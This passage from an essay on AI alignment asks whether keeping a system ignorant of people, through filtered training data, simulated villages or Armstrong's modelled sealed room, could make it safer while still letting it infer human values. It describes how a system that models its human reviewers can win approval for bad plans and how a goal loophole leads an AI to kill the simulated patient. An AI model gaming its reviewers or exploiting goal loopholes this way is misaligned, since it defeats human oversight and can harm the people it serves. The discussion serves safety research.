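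O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Filtering probably wouldn't work for a rough understanding of what people want either, because a system can get that from almost any text. Builders who want a system to be ignorant of people would do better to train it on something other than human writing than to filter that writing.

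The keepers couldn't rely on false information either. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about biology to the training data, and found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering. Training on these documents often made the filtered models score higher on the subject. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable than from sources that other training data contradict. If keepers mixed lies about people with true accounts, the system might just learn which documents to distrust.

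A system trained on filtered data can still use information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Similarly, a system that had never read any psychology could use a psychology article pasted into its instructions, so the people confining it would have to control what it reads in use as well as in training.

A system kept ignorant of people would be more useful for extrapolation if it could learn about them later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained without data on viral proteins. After its developers trained it on the missing data, they found no measurable gap between it and a model trained on all the data from the start. The operators of a confined system might likewise teach it about people once they trusted it,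 although O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it could need a lot of text.

### The case against modelling people

Knowledge of people lets a system influence them as well as infer their values. In 2019, Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI argued that the field should put more effort into AI systems that don't model humans at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that humans have to judge whether a system's work is any good. Suppose a system designs a transport network and engineers inspect the plan. They approve 95% of good plans. They also approve 10% of bad plans if the system knows only about transport, but 80% if it has learned what engineers like to see. If good and bad plans are equally likely to begin with, an approved plan is about 90% likely to be good in the first case, but only 54% likely in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student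 who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark no longer shows much about what the student knows.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer reverses a sign in the goal of a puzzle-solving system, it will avoid solving puzzles, but the same mistake in a system with an accurate model of what people want will make it aim for whatever they most want to avoid. Outsiders could also pressure a system that shares people's values by threatening the things it values. A detailed model of a person may itself be a person who can suffer, or an agent with its own aims.

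A system that doesn't model people can't infer what they would want, so it couldn't learn CEV. Other tasks would be harder too. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even specifying a useful task is hard without information about people, since a transport network, for example, is for people to use. Somebody would also have to decide what a manufacturing machine should make, and they ask how anyone would get from such a machine, or one that proves theorems, to a better future.

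A system that knows enough to choose well for Fred in effect has a model of him, whether it learned from his diary or from a programmer. It might need a great deal of information about people to extrapolate his volition, even if it could do physics well with very little.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that it is best to model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea in the first place. Partial confinement fits this advice poorly because it tends to produce something in between. Language models already persuade people better than elite debaters do, but they are poor at predicting how particular people will answer new questions. So a system may know enough to change someone's mind long before it knows enough to work out what that person would think after reflection.

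Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* considers a compromise in which an AI may model minds only in ways its programmers have approved. The AI could still be extremely good at material objects and technology. But the programmers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly affected, which in Fred's kitchen means nearly everything. The page also notes that the restriction would rule out some obvious ways for the AI to help find out what people value.

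A commenter there doubted that people would give up so much ability for safety. They also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could nearly control until it began to think about people, and thought such a fault would mean something was deeply wrong with the design. This seems a fair objection to using ignorance as a substitute for sound design, but it is weaker against using ignorance as an extra precaution during early tests. Yudkowsky doesn't intend CEV for the first AI anyone builds, so builders could start with a system that knows little about people and leave extrapolation to a later one.

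### Growing up in a simulated village

A simulated world could teach a system about minds without human text. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that an AI trained in a world generated by a program would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human writing and video.

Jacob Cannell made a proposal of this kind in a 2022 essay. He would raise AI agents in simulations he calls simboxes, where nobody has computers or any reason to suspect that the world is simulated. Developers would watch how the agents treat one another and keep the designs that produce altruistic agents. Chalmers also wanted to judge systems inside a simulated world, but Cannell focuses on whether the agents learn to care about what others value, or about others' ability to get what they want.

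Learning among simulated agents has a great advantage over watching Fred, because builders who wrote the agents' reward functions can check the system's inferences against them. A system could practise on millions of agents with different goals and biases, and become very good at inferring what an agent wants from what it does.

The system might be worse at inferring what real people value. Suppose the rationality parameter β is 1 for every simulated villager, so the system learns that someone who picks A over B nine times out of ten values A 2.2 units more than B. It will then infer that gap for Fred and Steve, two real people who both pick A that often. If β is 1 for Steve but 0.5 for Fred, Fred's real gap is 4.4, and the system will give his wish half its proper weight.

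The builders could vary β, along with the villagers' habits of lying, forgetting and deceiving themselves, so that the system learns to consider many kinds of mind. What it learns should then carry over better to real people if they fall within the range simulated, but nothing in the simulation shows whether they do. If no villager ever made up a noble excuse for a killing, the system might believe what Fred says about Steve.

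If the builders instead modelled the villagers on real people, the simulation would pass on the builders' knowledge and mistakes. For example, if the villagers overreacted as much as Park and colleagues' simulated participants did, the system would learn to expect the same of real people.

The lessons that depend least on the details of human psychology would probably carry over best. The system might learn that agents often act on false beliefs, that they can want things they don't pursue, and that it should keep several theories of what someone wants. Caring about others' power to get what they want might carry over too. A system that couldn't tell whether Fred wanted the diamond or the box could give him both boxes. That would help him today, but it wouldn't show what he would want after years of thought. The system would also still have to recognise a human being as an agent with wants.

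### One modelled person in a room

Stuart Armstrong's *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* makes the simulated world much smaller. The builders write an extremely detailed model of a sealed room containing one person, medical equipment, and a month of supplies. The AI's goal refers only to this imaginary room. If the person has cancer, the goal is for the person to be alive and free of it. Armstrong expects the AI to begin by killing the person, because the builders' definition of "alive and not having cancer" will have a loophole. The builders then fix the definition and rerun the simulation, repeating both steps until they get a treatment they can adapt for real patients.

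Rerunning the room would be very useful for extrapolation. The real Fred can hear the argument for leaving his money to strangers for the first time only once. The builders could restart a modelled Fred, reverse the order of the arguments, and see whether he wrote a different will. If they extended his supplies, they could also compare the results of giving him one year to think and giving him ten.

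But Armstrong's method requires an almost perfect model of the person, at least as good as a whole-brain emulation, and he considers using worse models an unsolved problem. The builders would have to put into the room nearly everything the system was supposed to find out about Fred as he is now. The system could still learn how Fred would respond to new arguments. Armstrong also suggests making the modelled person obedient and dumb, so that the AI has no need to manipulate them and can't use them for anything complicated. That may be acceptable for a cancer patient, but an obedient, dumb version of Fred would no longer have Fred's volition.

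Readers objected that a conscious person in the room might suffer intense pain for long periods, and Armstrong replied that he hadn't considered this. Restarting Fred to test another order of arguments raises a similar problem, since each run may create a person and then end his life.

Armstrong warns against testing an AI in a virtual world and then letting it act in the real one, because the two are so different. A prediction from the room could at least be checked. If the modelled Fred always gives up the idea of killing Steve after hearing a certain argument, somebody could put that argument to the real Fred and see what he does. A system that can only watch would have to wait until Fred happened to hear it.
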